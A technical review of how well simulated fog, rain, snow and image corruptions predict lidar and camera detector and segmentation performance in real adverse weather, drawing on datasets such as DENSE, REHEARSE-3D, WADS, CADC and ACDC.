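No published study seems to compare how much performance a lidar detector trained only in clear weather loses in simulated fog and in real fog of the same density. Hahner and colleagues came closest, with clear-trained detectors, a simulator and real foggy scenes, but they report the clear-trained scores only for real weather. Running those five detectors on DENSE's 1,847 clear test scenes with simulated fog would supply the missing scores but would not complete the comparison.

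The fog density would still not match, because DENSE's road recordings have no measured meteorological optical range (MOR). The "dense" category covers an even wider range of signal loss for a lidar than for a camera, since an object 30 m away returns 17% of its clear-air signal at an MOR of 100 m but 0.25% at an MOR of 30 m.

Differences in labeling would also distort the comparison. DENSE's annotators first drew boxes in the lidar and radar points, and where an object had too few points, they drew only a two-dimensional box in the camera image. The three-dimensional test therefore leaves out cars that real fog nearly erased from the point cloud, whereas simulated fog keeps the labels for such cars, as it does in camera images.

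The chamber recordings have known fog densities, but Bijelic and colleagues labelled them only with 2D boxes because the lidar data were too poor for anything else. A test could still run a lidar detector that predicts 2D boxes, such as the SSD version above, on both the clear chamber recordings with simulated fog added and the foggy ones, much as Segonne and Duthon did for cameras.

Recent validation studies compare simulated lidar signals with measured ones. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* compares a virtual lidar with measurements of the echo over time, and Alavi, Illing and Campean (2025), in *Quantifying automotive lidar system uncertainty in adverse weather*, compare their models in the CARLA driving simulator with published measurements. These comparisons can rule out a bad model, but they don't establish a detector's miss rate, because a detector may tolerate losing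 half of a car's points or fail after losing a few important ones.

### How much light the droplets send back

Hahner and colleagues calculate the backscatter coefficient b as 0.046/MOR, so their simulated fog always produces the same false echo at a given MOR. But two real fogs with the same MOR can scatter different amounts of light back to the sensor if their droplets differ in size. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues therefore recalculated b in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024), using Mie theory, the full solution for light scattering from a sphere, and summing over a range of droplet sizes.

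They added each version of the fog to KITTI's clear scans, trained the detector PV-RCNN++ on the result, and tested it on fog of the same kind. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) over cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

| Fog | How they found b | b | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | From MOR | 0.0011 | 90.8 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Strong | From droplet sizes | 0.0202 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
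| Moderate | From MOR | 0.0006 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 85.2 |
| Moderate | From droplet sizes (gamma distribution) | 0.0129 | 92.5 | 87.7 | 84.8 |
| Moderate | From droplet sizes (power law) | 0.0191 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 81.9 |

In strong fog, the extinction coefficient was 0.029 per metre in both versions. Only the backscatter changed, rising 18-fold, and mAP fell by 1 to 3 points. At moderate difficulty, the pedestrian score fell from 76.8 to 74.5, while the car score rose from 90.6 to 91.2. The power-law result is harder to interpret because its extinction coefficient was also higher, at 0.026 per metre instead of 0.019.

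Both sides of this comparison are simulated, so it cannot show which is closer to real fog. Shinde and colleagues treat the denser cloud of false points as more realistic and the higher scores from the MOR formula as overestimates, but they have no recordings from real fog to support this. They also trained their detectors on the fog used in the test. The score of a detector trained only on clear-weather data might drop much more when the backscatter rises 18-fold.

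Part of that 18-fold difference may be an artifact of how backscatter is defined. Scientists define it in two ways that differ by a factor of 4π, or about 12.6, and Hahner and colleagues' model requires the smaller value. Dividing 0.0202 by 4π gives 0.0016, which is not far from 0.0011. The fog densities also differ, because Shinde and colleagues used an MOR of 40 m to calculate b, but an extinction coefficient of 0.029 corresponds to an MOR of about 103 m. With that MOR, the formula would give a b of 0.0004, so a real difference of three or four times could remain.

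The chamber benchmark gives a little physical evidence that droplet size matters. At an MOR of about 13 m, all four lidars did worse in fog with smaller droplets. In thinner fog, the Velodyne sensors did equally well or better with smaller droplets, and the Ibeo sensors showed no visible difference. These results suggest that droplet size has a modest effect at the fog densities a car is likely to encounter.

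### Simulated rain and sprinkler rain on the same scenes

Rain weakens a lidar pulse much less than fog does. According to the haze formula in Halder and colleagues' renderer, an object 30 m away in rain of 50 mm/h would still return about 77% of its clear-air signal. False points from individual drops are therefore a larger part of the problem, and *REHEARSE-3D* allows a direct comparison of simulated and physical false points.

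The dataset contains scans from a 256-line lidar of parked cars, dummies and other targets on the CARISSMA track, some taken in dry conditions and some under sprinklers set to 10, 25 or 50 mm/h. The researchers also added simulated rain to the dry scans at the same three rates, with drops 0.5 to 6 mm wide. Unlike Hahner and colleagues' fog algorithm, this simulation first reconstructs the pulses that produced no return, so it can put raindrops in front of open sky.

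The researchers then ran two programs designed to separate rain points from other points. 3D-OutDet, from 2024, is a neural network that learns from labelled rain points. DSOR, from 2021, is a statistical filter that flags points unusually far from their neighbours. The table gives the percentage overlap (IoU) between the points each program flagged and the labelled rain points.

| Rain setting | 3D-OutDet, simulated | 3D-OutDet, sprinkler | DSOR, simulated | DSOR, sprinkler |
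|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 99.99 | 96.8 | 55.0 | 16.5 |
| 25 mm/h | 99.99 | 93.9 | 68.9 | 29.5 |
| 50 mm/h | 99.99 | 94.9 | 78.3 | 19.1 |

Simulated rain was much easier for the DSOR filter to remove than sprinkler rain. At 50 mm/h, DSOR missed 0.4% of the simulated rain points but 61% of the sprinkler ones. Only 27% of the points it flagged in sprinkler rain were rain, compared with 79% in simulated rain. A developer who tested this filter on simulated rain would expect it to remove almost all the rain points, but it would miss most of them on the track.

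The reason may be that DSOR looks for isolated points. Simulated drops are isolated, but the sprinkler's false points probably lie closer together or nearer to real surfaces. Wind, gusts of spray and drops that overlap within one laser beam could all cause this. 3D-OutDet's near-perfect score also supports this explanation, since a network can learn the simple rule a program uses to place drops.

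Errors in the settings can't explain the gap. The track delivered less rain than it was set to, but DSOR did worse at every sprinkler setting than in the lightest simulated rain. Labels may explain part of 3D-OutDet's smaller gap. In the sprinkler scans, an automatic rule labels any point above the road as rain unless it falls inside an object's box, so it can mislabel some points. The simulated rain points are labeled exactly because the simulation adds them itself.

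*REHEARSE-3D* doesn't report the most informative test, which would train 3D-OutDet on either simulated or sprinkler rain and test it on the other. If a network trained on simulated drops found most of the sprinkler drops, the two would share the features that matter for cleaning a scan. Training on simulated rain would be of little use for this task if the network failed. The near-perfect scores on simulated rain show only that the network learned the simulation.

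The study also ran no object detector, so it does not show whether rain points that a filter misses cause a false alarm, hide part of a pedestrian or have no effect. The researchers believe that their sprinkler rain is closer to natural rain than the simulation is, which seems likely, but the dataset has no natural rain to confirm it.

Parked cars also throw up no spray, and on a wet motorway spray may cause more false points than the rain itself. A detector could mistake a plume of spray for a solid obstacle, and a test with only falling rain would not reveal this error. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator*, simulate the water that tyres lift and push aside. The amount depends on the car's speed and the depth of water on the road, and the droplets drift in the turbulent air behind the car. Adding this data to the training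 set improved detection on real rainy recordings from Waymo, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the simulated plumes with measured ones point by point.

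## Simulated snow compared with real snowy roads

Snow interferes with sensors in three ways. Flakes in the air block light and return false echoes, snow on roads and objects changes their colour and shape, and snow stuck to a lens or lidar window hides part of the scene. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), or CADC, a set of winter drives around Waterloo, Ontario, lists all three among the difficulties of winter driving. Most simulations add only the flakes, which is a serious gap because falling snow and lying snow often occur separately, as when snow covers a street under a clear sky or flakes melt as soon as they touch the road.

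### Snowflakes in a laser beam

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) introduced a lidar snow model that several later datasets use. The model starts from a scan taken in clear weather and a snowfall rate of up to 2.5 mm of water per hour. For each of the sensor's laser lines, it scatters flakes at random over a flat disc around the car. The flakes are opaque spheres that reflect 90% of the light and cannot overlap, and their sizes follow a distribution from 1958.

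For each recorded point, the program finds the flakes that lie inside the beam, which widens by 3 mm per metre. It works out the share of the beam's angle that each flake blocks, leaving out any part that a nearer flake already shades. The remaining share reaches the object. Each echo has a strength proportional to

(reflectivity × share of the beam)/distance².

The program adds up the echoes and keeps the highest peak, so a strong echo from a snowflake replaces the object's point with a false one.

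Suppose a snowflake 3 mm wide that reflects 90% of the light floats 5 m from the sensor, in front of a car 30 m away that reflects 50%. The beam is 15 mm wide at 5 m, so the flake blocks a fifth of it. The flake's echo is 0.9 × 0.2/25, or 0.0072, and the car's is 0.5 × 0.8/900, or 0.0004, so the lidar records the flake instead of the car. At 15 m the same flake blocks only 7% of the beam and returns about half as much light as the car, so the car's point stays in place and its intensity drops by 7%.

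The flat disc exaggerates how much of the beam one flake can block. By area, a round 3 mm flake covers only 4% of a round 15 mm beam, not 20%. This exaggeration doesn't prove that the simulated snow is too harsh, because the effect on a whole scan also depends on how many flakes the program draws. The program has a clearer fault. Like the same team's fog simulation, it starts from recorded points, so it puts no flakes in front of open sky.

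Snowfall often leaves the road wet, and Hahner and colleagues found that wetness was the main reason why road points went missing in DENSE's recordings. Water reflects much of a slanting pulse away from the car. Some light enters the film, scatters off the asphalt and leaves again, while the rest bounces between asphalt and water surface. Adding up all the bounces gives the road's reflectivity under water:

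T = T₁·ρ·T₂/(1 − ρ·r).

T₁ and T₂ are the fractions of light that pass into and out of the water, ρ is the reflectivity of dry asphalt, and r is the fraction that the water surface reflects back down. The program mixes wet and dry reflectivity according to the depth of the water and deletes any road point whose signal falls below the sensor's noise level. It simulates falling flakes and wet ground, but not snow on the ground or a dirty sensor.

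### Lidar detectors in DENSE's snow

Hahner and colleagues trained seven detectors on 3,469 clear DENSE scenes, with simulated snow added to every tenth one, and tested them on 3,916 real snowy scenes. They graded snowfall by counting suspected snow points in a 10 m long box in front of the car, with 10 to 79 points classed as light and 80 or more as heavy.

The table gives average precision for cars. The first three columns of scores are for detectors trained only in clear weather. The last three give scores for heavy snowfall again after, respectively, filtering out suspected snow points, training with LISA's simpler snow, and training with the full simulation.

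| Detector | Clear | Light snow | Heavy snow | Heavy, filtered | Heavy, LISA | Heavy, full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 38.6 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 41.3 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 40.9 | 38.7 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| Part-A² | 42.8 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 35.9 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
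| SECOND | 42.1 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 37.0 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 31.4 |

Heavy snowfall lowered the scores of detectors trained on clear weather by 5 to 7 points, far less than dense fog did. Training with the full simulation recovered 0.5 to 2.1 points, or 7% to 37% of the loss. Filtering made every detector worse because the filter also removes real lidar points. It lowered PV-RCNN's score by almost 4 points even in clear weather.

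Adding wet ground to the simulated snowflakes did not reliably improve the results. Four of the seven detectors did better in heavy snowfall when they trained on flakes alone. These results also measure the gains from training on simulated snow, so they don't show how detectors trained in clear weather would perform in it. For such a test, the severity would be fairly easy to match roughly by counting false points in the same box in the simulated scans.

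*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), which presents a newer framework for adapting lidar scans to other sensors and to bad weather, reports a similar result on CADC's real snow. Adapting the KITTI scans in a mixed training set to snow raised one of the scores for cars from 32.6 to 39.5, but training on CADC's real snow alone gave 47.9.

### Cars that are easier to detect in heavier snow

On two other datasets, detectors found more cars as the snowfall became heavier. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, labelled 30,104 cars in WADS, a set of lidar recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Snow points make up as much as 28% of a WADS scan. They ran five detectors trained on clear KITTI scans, and all five scored higher in the snowier scans, mainly because they missed fewer cars. The trend was the same in CADC, after Yang and Bos retrained the detectors to suit its coarser lidar.

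The snowflakes themselves did not improve detection. Removing suspected snow points from the WADS scans raised average precision by a mean of 6.72%, and the upward trend remained. Removing them from the CADC scans made almost no difference.

The number of lidar points on each car did rise with snowfall in both datasets (a correlation of 0.82 in WADS and 0.73 in CADC). The cars in WADS's snowier scans were not significantly closer to the sensor. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on cars makes them bigger and easier for lidar to detect. Clean paint reflects a pulse that hits at an angle away from the sensor, while snow scatters some of it back. Their separate measurements of clean and snow-covered vehicles support both parts of this explanation. Flakes close to the bodywork could also be counted as car points, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the trend remained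 after filtering.

DENSE shows the opposite trend, with scores 1.4 to 3.2 points lower in heavy snowfall than in light. The cars in DENSE may have carried less snow, perhaps because more of them were moving, or the heavy-snowfall scenes may have been harder for other reasons. Some of those scenes include snow dust that other vehicles threw up. Neither result measures the effect of snowfall alone, because the streets and traffic changed along with the weather.

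If Yang and Bos are right, a simulation that adds only flakes predicts too many missed cars when the cars are covered in snow. It might be about right for a car that has just left a garage. The same may not be true of pedestrians, who rarely stand still long enough to collect much snow and whom Yang and Bos have not yet tested.

A better test could use CADC+, a dataset built to measure how snow affects detection (*How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025). It pairs 74 snowy sequences with clear ones recorded in the same season, on similar roads and with the same vehicle. A developer could add simulated flakes to the clear sequences and compare the resulting drop in detection performance with the drop in real snow.

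### Simulated flakes and labelled snow points

The simulated flakes can also be checked against snow points that people have labelled. WADS has separate labels for falling and accumulated snow, but only for 1,828 scans, according to *LiSnowNet* (2022). Its simulated counterpart, SnowyKITTI, has more than 40,000 scans. In *4DenoiseNet*, Seppänen, Ojala and Tammi (2022) made it by running the Hahner simulator on KITTI scans at snowfall rates of 0.5 to 3 mm/h.

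Their network, 4DenoiseNet, looks for points that have no close neighbours in the current scan or the previous one. On SnowyKITTI, its overlap (IoU) with the true snow points was 97.5% in light snowfall, 97.6% in medium and 97.7% in heavy. Two filters with fixed rules scored 43% to 45%. The network's score is nearly perfect and doesn't fall as the snow gets heavier, which suggests that the network, like 3D-OutDet on simulated rain, had learned the simulator's rule.

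When Seppänen and colleagues tested their networks, trained on simulated snow, on CADC's real snow, the networks relied too heavily on echo strength. 4DenoiseNet worked better after the team removed echo strength from its input and retrained it. Either the simulated echo strengths are wrong or the two lidars record echo strength differently, but the test can't show which. The team judged the results by eye, without a score, because CADC's snow points have no labels.

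*3D-OutDet* covers WADS and SnowyKITTI, and cleaning the WADS scans with its network improved a segmentation network's mIoU by up to 5.08%. As with simulated and sprinkler rain, training on one dataset and testing on the other would be more informative, after putting the echo strengths of the two lidars on a common scale.

The labels also differ. *TripleMixer* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator to make another large dataset, Weather-KITTI, and labelled a point as snow if the simulator had moved it, so snow in that dataset is always airborne. In WADS, snow can also be a solid bank beside the road, which a car must not drive into and a filter should not delete.

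Newer generators can inherit these gaps. In *OmniLiDAR*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce lidar scans from a short text description, but its snowy training scans came from a physical simulation, so it learned from computed flakes, however convincing its snow looks. *SLiDE* (2022) avoids this by recording real snow points with a stationary lidar and inserting them into clear nuScenes scans, though the road and cars in those scans still have no snow on them.

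### How the common camera corruption works

A widely used method for adding simulated snow to camera images comes from a 2019 set of image corruptions by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. The program fills a blank layer with random noise, enlarges the noise so that the specks become blobs, and erases all but the brightest blobs. It blurs these in one direction to make streaks. It then whitens the photograph and adds the streaks twice, the second time upside down.

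The whitening mixes the photograph with a brighter grey copy. At level 3 of 5, a grey pixel of brightness g, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes

0.7g + 0.3(1.5g + 0.5) = 1.15g + 0.15.

The formula contains no distance, so, unlike fog or distant snowfall, it whitens a pedestrian at 5 m and one at 80 m alike. It also increases the difference between two grey pixels by 15%, except that all pixels above 188 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 become pure white. A dark coat against a pale wall therefore stays easy to see, while a white road marking on pale concrete may vanish. The streaks then cover parts of both.

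*Prior-based Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Hazy and Rainy Conditions* (2019) uses an older, even simpler formula, in which a snowy image is a clean image plus a layer of snow. Both methods leave the road, the pavement and the roofs of cars as they were. The 2019 corruption can still be useful for comparing models, given its correlation of 0.867 with real snow in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests.

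### Lying snow and the ground classes

ACDC's scores are more consistent with errors caused by snow on the ground than by falling flakes. DeepLabv3+ trained on snow did worse on sidewalks than its fog-trained version did in fog, but much better on people. Falling flakes should make people harder to recognise than sidewalks, because people are small and often far away, while a sidewalk is a broad strip near the car. Snow on the ground has the opposite effect because it hides the kerb and gives the road and sidewalk the same colour, while a person in dark clothes stands out against it.

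The evidence is indirect, since the fog and snow images show different streets and the network had already trained on snow. The types of error would be better evidence of the cause than the scores. Snow on the ground should mostly make the network confuse road, sidewalk and terrain (grass and similar ground) with one another, while falling snow should spread errors over the whole image. ACDC has only about 100 snowy validation images, going by the split in *ICM*, so a score for terrain could depend on a few dozen verges.

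The common snow corruption leaves the kerb and the green grass in place, so it probably under-predicts these mix-ups. The average score would hardly reveal this, because ACDC has 19 classes and losing 20 points on each of the three ground classes would lower mIoU by only about 3. The consequences can be larger on real roads. *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, 2026), which announces 22,000 sets of sensor data from Finland, mentions vanished road markings and "ghost objects" as well as flakes.

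A driving simulator can add snow on the ground by changing a surface's material. AirSim, an open-source simulator, has one setting for falling snow and another for snow on the road, which works only on surfaces that a developer has prepared. Turning asphalt white is a reasonable start, but it does not reproduce buried kerbs, narrowed lanes or the dark tracks that wheels leave in real snow.

### Why snow is hard to match for severity

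A severity-matched camera test would need real and synthetic snow with the same snowfall rate, flakes and ground cover. As with rain, the rate alone is a weak guide to visibility. Snowflakes also contain air, so the earlier formula for drops of one size needs their density relative to water, s:

β = 3R/(s·D·v).

Two snowfalls can give the same reading in a gauge that melts the snow but differ widely in visibility. For 3 mm flakes falling at a rate of 2.5 mm of water per hour, the meteorological optical range (MOR) is about 430 m if the flakes are a tenth as dense as water and fall at 1 m/s. It is about 1,700 m if they are a fifth as dense as water and fall at 2 m/s.

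Snow cover on the ground depends on the previous days' weather, the temperature, salting and ploughing. It needs to be measured separately, perhaps as the share of the road that is white.

Datasets measure snow in several other ways. *CF-YOLO* (2022) introduces 2,100 real snowy photographs and grades them by how much of the objects the snow covers. Hahner and colleagues count lidar points in front of the car. The common snow corruption has levels from 1 to 5 with no physical unit. Snow100K, which *WeatherRemover* (2026) uses to train and test snow removal, has synthetic images of varying intensity and 1,329 real ones. A developer can't convert one of these scales into another, so "heavy snow" may mean very different things in two papers.

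### Drones in a simulated winter

A simulator can at least keep the scene the same while the weather changes. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) did this for cameras that watch for drones over cities, re-rendering 15 existing simulated sequences in rain, fog and snow with the same buildings, camera and flight path. The snow is made of particles that move through the 3D scene, so buildings can hide them, unlike the streaks of the common corruption.

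Seven YOLO drone detectors, from YOLOv5 to YOLOv11, were trained on clear simulated images and some real ones. Snow raised their miss rate by 15.8 percentage points on average and fog by 12.7. False alarms hardly increased in either, so most of the added errors were missed drones. Average precision reflected this less clearly, falling by only about 8 points in snow and 6 in fog at a lenient overlap threshold.

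Snowflakes account for only part of the 15.8 points. Lenhard and colleagues rendered snow only in winter scenes, with bare or snow-covered trees and dimmer light, but the matching clear images show spring or summer. Fog appears in all three of their seasons, so comparing snow with fog isn't quite fair either. Autumn scenes with falling leaves also had different trees, yet their scores barely changed, which suggests that a change of foliage need not lower scores much. Comparing the snowy scenes with the dataset's sunny winter scenes would remove most of the doubt.

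The real test images can't confirm either figure, because they show hardly any visible snowfall or fog, though some show winter scenes with bare trees or snow on the ground. Lenhard and colleagues filmed two sites in winter and summer with a fixed camera. Their own detector missed 21% of drones in winter and 31% in summer at one site, and 2.5% and 7.6% at the other. Bare trees may make a drone easier to see, although the real flights also differed between seasons. If bare trees do help, the simulated winter could have hidden some of the harm done by the snowflakes.

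Adding the new images to the training set lowered the miss rate on one real dataset by 4.4 points on average and left it almost unchanged on another. This result supports using simulated seasons for training, but it is little help in predicting how many drones a detector would miss in a real snowstorm.

### Snow on the sensor

None of the simulations above includes snow on the sensor. Slush blocks the same directions in frame after frame, as drops on a windscreen do, so a test without it predicts too few long runs of missed detections.

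The size of the error again depends on where the sensor is mounted. *DA-RAW* (2023) uses snowy images from cameras behind a windscreen and outside the vehicle. A developer could record which parts of a particular sensor get covered during winter drives, then mask the same parts in clear-weather data. That would be easier than simulating how slush sticks to glass, and the masks would come from real snow.

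## Whether models rank the same on synthetic weather and on ACDC

Synthetic weather could rank models correctly even if it looks little like real weather, and a correct ranking is all a developer needs to choose among them. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this for segmentation by scoring the same models on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC's real fog, rain, snow and night images, then calculating how closely the two sets of scores correlate.

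All the models were trained only on clear-weather Cityscapes images. The paper's table lists 26 Cityscapes models, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). Many are closely related, including six sizes of SegFormer and five of InternImage.

### Fifteen corruptions at one severity level

The synthetic images use the 2019 set of corruptions that includes the snow effect described earlier. Four of the 15 corruptions imitate weather or light: snow, frost, fog and brightness. The other 11 are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, and changes in contrast, shape, resolution and JPEG compression.

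Each corruption has five severity levels, which are program settings, not amounts of weather. For fog, the program adds a random cloudy pattern to the image and rescales it to the normal brightness range. If the image contains some pure white, the scene keeps 40%, 33%, 29%, 29% and 25% of its contrast at levels 1 to 5. This reduction doesn't depend on distance, so at level 3 pedestrians 5 m and 80 m away both keep 29%. Real fog that left 29% at 50 m would have an MOR of about 120 m, and would leave the nearer pedestrian with 88% and the farther one with 13%.

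Agnihotri and colleagues used severity level 3 for every corruption and had no measured severity in ACDC to match it to. The choice of level can affect the ranking as well as the scores. A very weak corruption would leave every model with its clear-weather score, so the ranking would be the same as in clear weather. If the corruption were very strong, all the models would fail, and the small differences left between them would be mostly chance. Agnihotri and colleagues say they would have liked to test other severity levels.

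Even two synthetic fogs at the same level can produce very different results. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group in Mannheim, tests 61 object detectors at level 3. The detectors kept reasonable scores on most corruptions but failed almost completely on a version of fog that depends on distance.

### What the correlations mean for a choice of model

The table gives the Pearson correlations that Agnihotri and colleagues published and two columns calculated from them. The 95% range allows for chance in a sample of 26 models. The last column estimates how often two models picked at random would rank in the same order on synthetic and ACDC images, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores follow bell curves, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

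| Synthetic test | Real images | Correlation | 95% range | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

Synthetic snow would rank about five in six pairs of models correctly, which is useful for weeding out weak models. Synthetic fog does little better than guessing. Both estimates are for random pairs, and accuracy is likely to be lower when a developer is choosing between two good models with similar scores. The ranges are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 26 models were independent, although six are different sizes of SegFormer.

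The result for the mean of all corruptions doesn't depend much on how one scores the models. Using each model's score on its worst corruption instead of its average score gave a slightly higher correlation with ACDC. With accuracy averaged over classes instead of mIoU, the two correlations were 0.78 and 0.86, and with accuracy over all pixels they were 0.69 and 0.77.

None of these numbers gives the size of the loss, and Agnihotri and colleagues plot the scores on graphs without listing them.

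In the main text of their paper, they write that the strong average result means "we do not need to go into the wild" for images of bad weather. Under the graphs, they make the weaker claim that corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", and they conclude that some corruptions, including fog, need improvement. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, but even relative analysis is unreliable for fog.

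### Would the clear-weather score do as well?

Good models tend to do well on all kinds of images. A large modern network will probably beat a small old one on clear, noisy and foggy images alike, so scores on a synthetic corruption could correlate with scores in real weather even if the corruption doesn't resemble weather. To be worth running, a synthetic test should predict how models rank in real weather better than their clear-weather scores do, since those are already available. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report this comparison.

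*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2024) compared the clear-weather scores of 40 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes with their scores in each ACDC condition. The correlation was 0.78 for fog, 0.64 for rain, 0.54 for snow and 0.39 for night. Clear-weather scores therefore predict scores in fog fairly well and scores in snow poorly.

The supplement to *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* also reports that the 40 models' scores on synthetic fog correlated with their scores in real fog at 0.70. Their clear-weather scores correlated with the real-fog scores at 0.78. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that synthetic fog predicted the real-fog ranking better than clear-weather scores did.

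A *partial correlation* would measure directly what a synthetic test adds. It asks whether models that do better on the test than their clear scores suggest also do better than expected in real weather. If r₁ is the correlation between the synthetic and real scores, r₂ that between the clear and real scores, and r₃ that between the clear and synthetic scores, the partial correlation is

(r₁ − r₂·r₃)/√((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)).

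Across models, scores on synthetic fog correlate with scores on real fog at 0.70, and scores on clear images correlate with scores on real fog at 0.78. Neither team publishes the correlation between clear and synthetic-fog scores. If it were 0.8, the partial correlation between synthetic-fog and real-fog scores, controlling for clear scores, would be only 0.20, and most of the apparent agreement would come from general model quality. A value that high is plausible, because *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong correlation between clear scores and worst-corruption scores for both segmentation and detection.

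The two teams also used the same type of fog corruption and the same real dataset, but the correlation was 0.35 with one set of models and 0.70 with the other. Chance alone could explain much of this difference, since the 95% range for the second figure, 0.50 to 0.83, overlaps the range for the first. The choice of models probably matters too, because a set that mixes very good and very bad models will usually give a higher correlation than a set of similar ones, whatever the quality of the fog.

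### Why frost predicts fog better than fog does

The frost corruption overlays a partly transparent photograph of frost on the image. It correlated with real fog at 0.68, almost twice the value for synthetic fog. Frost doesn't look like fog and its effect doesn't depend on distance, so the correlation can't come from an accurate imitation of fog. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect a model in moderately similar ways. Frost may also be a better general test of whether a network can work from incomplete evidence, an ability that would help in fog too.

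Fréchet inception distance, used earlier for rendered rain, measures how different two sets of images are. In the supplement from Loiseau and colleagues, clear Cityscapes images have a distance of 195 from ACDC's snow images, and adding the snow corruption raises it to 211. By this measure, the corrupted images resemble real snow less than the clear ones do, although Agnihotri and colleagues found that they rank models well. ACDC shows different streets from Cityscapes, which makes both distances large.

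If a synthetic corruption doesn't resemble real weather, its ranking is harder to trust for a new model, even if it matched the real ranking for earlier ones. A network trained on images with frost pasted over them would score higher on the frost corruption, perhaps much higher, but might not improve in real fog. The earlier correlation would then mislead, because it came from models trained on neither frost corruption nor real fog. The YOLO detectors trained on rendered fog showed the same problem, with nearly equal scores in that fog but very different ones in real haze.

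The low fog correlation might also be due to a narrow spread in the real scores. If most models cope well with ACDC's fog, their scores lie close together, and small prediction errors are enough to change the ranking. If a test predicts real scores with a typical error e, and those scores have a standard deviation s, the correlation is √(1 − e²/s²). With an error of 5 points, the correlation is 0.87 when the standard deviation is 10 points and 0.35 when it is 5.34 points. These correlations match the published values for snow and fog, respectively, so synthetic fog could in principle predict real scores as accurately as synthetic snow does.

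But a narrow spread can't be the whole explanation, because frost and synthetic fog were compared with the same real fog scores and frost predicted them much better. The clear-weather scores of Loiseau and colleagues' 40 models also predicted their real fog scores well, so at least that larger set had genuine differences between models to predict.

### Weather from an image generator

Loiseau and colleagues mainly propose replacing simple corruptions with images from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text descriptions. They first trained an added network, ControlNet, on Cityscapes images, their label maps and automatic captions, so that the label map determines the layout of the street. To make a snowy test image, they took the label map and caption of a Cityscapes validation image and added "in snow" to the caption. The model then generated a new street with the same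 layout, so the original label map could serve as the correct answer. The method used no ACDC images, and about 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation.

The next table shows how well each kind of image predicted the 40 models' scores in real conditions. The default generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger one is SDXL. TSIT is an image-translation network trained on real bad-weather images.

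| Real condition | Clear images | Default generator | Larger generator | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 (Foggy Cityscapes method), 0.70 (fog corruption) |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 (TSIT) |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 (TSIT) |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 (TSIT) |

For rain, snow and night, scores on the generated images predict how models rank on ACDC much better than clear-weather scores do. This is the best evidence that synthetic images can carry information about weather itself. If r₃ were again 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.83 for the default generator's snow, compared with 0.20 for the fog corruption.

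The results for fog are less convincing. The default generator did no better than clear images, while the larger one reached 0.89, somewhat higher than the fog formula with depth, which reached 0.82. The larger generator was slightly worse for snow and night, so a developer without real foggy images couldn't have known which generator to use.

It is also unclear whether generated snow beats the much simpler snow corruption. The generators scored 0.85 and 0.82, while Agnihotri and colleagues reported 0.867 for the corruption on a different set of models. Loiseau and colleagues argue that simple corruptions are inadequate, but the correlation they give is for fog. Running the snow corruption on the same 40 models would be an easy way to settle the question.

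### A correct order with the wrong scores

Loiseau and colleagues list the scores of four models in snow, which makes it possible to compare losses as well as ranks.

| Model | Clear Cityscapes | Real snow | Generated snow | Real loss | Generated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 36.6 | 34.4 | 32.9 | 35.1 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 57.3 | 43.9 | 23.6 | 37.0 |
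| SETR | 76.9 | 61.7 | 46.5 | 15.2 | 30.4 |

Generated snow ranks the four models in the same order as real snow, whereas the clear-weather scores rank SETR third, though it is the best model in real snow. But the generated images over-predict every model's loss, by 2 points for MobileNet and by 15 for SETR, whose predicted loss is twice the real one. If the required score were 55, SegFormer and SETR would pass in real snow, but all four models would fail in generated snow. The real losses also include the effect of changing from Cityscapes to Swiss streets and another camera, so the snow itself probably lowered the scores less than the table suggests, and the over-prediction may be larger.

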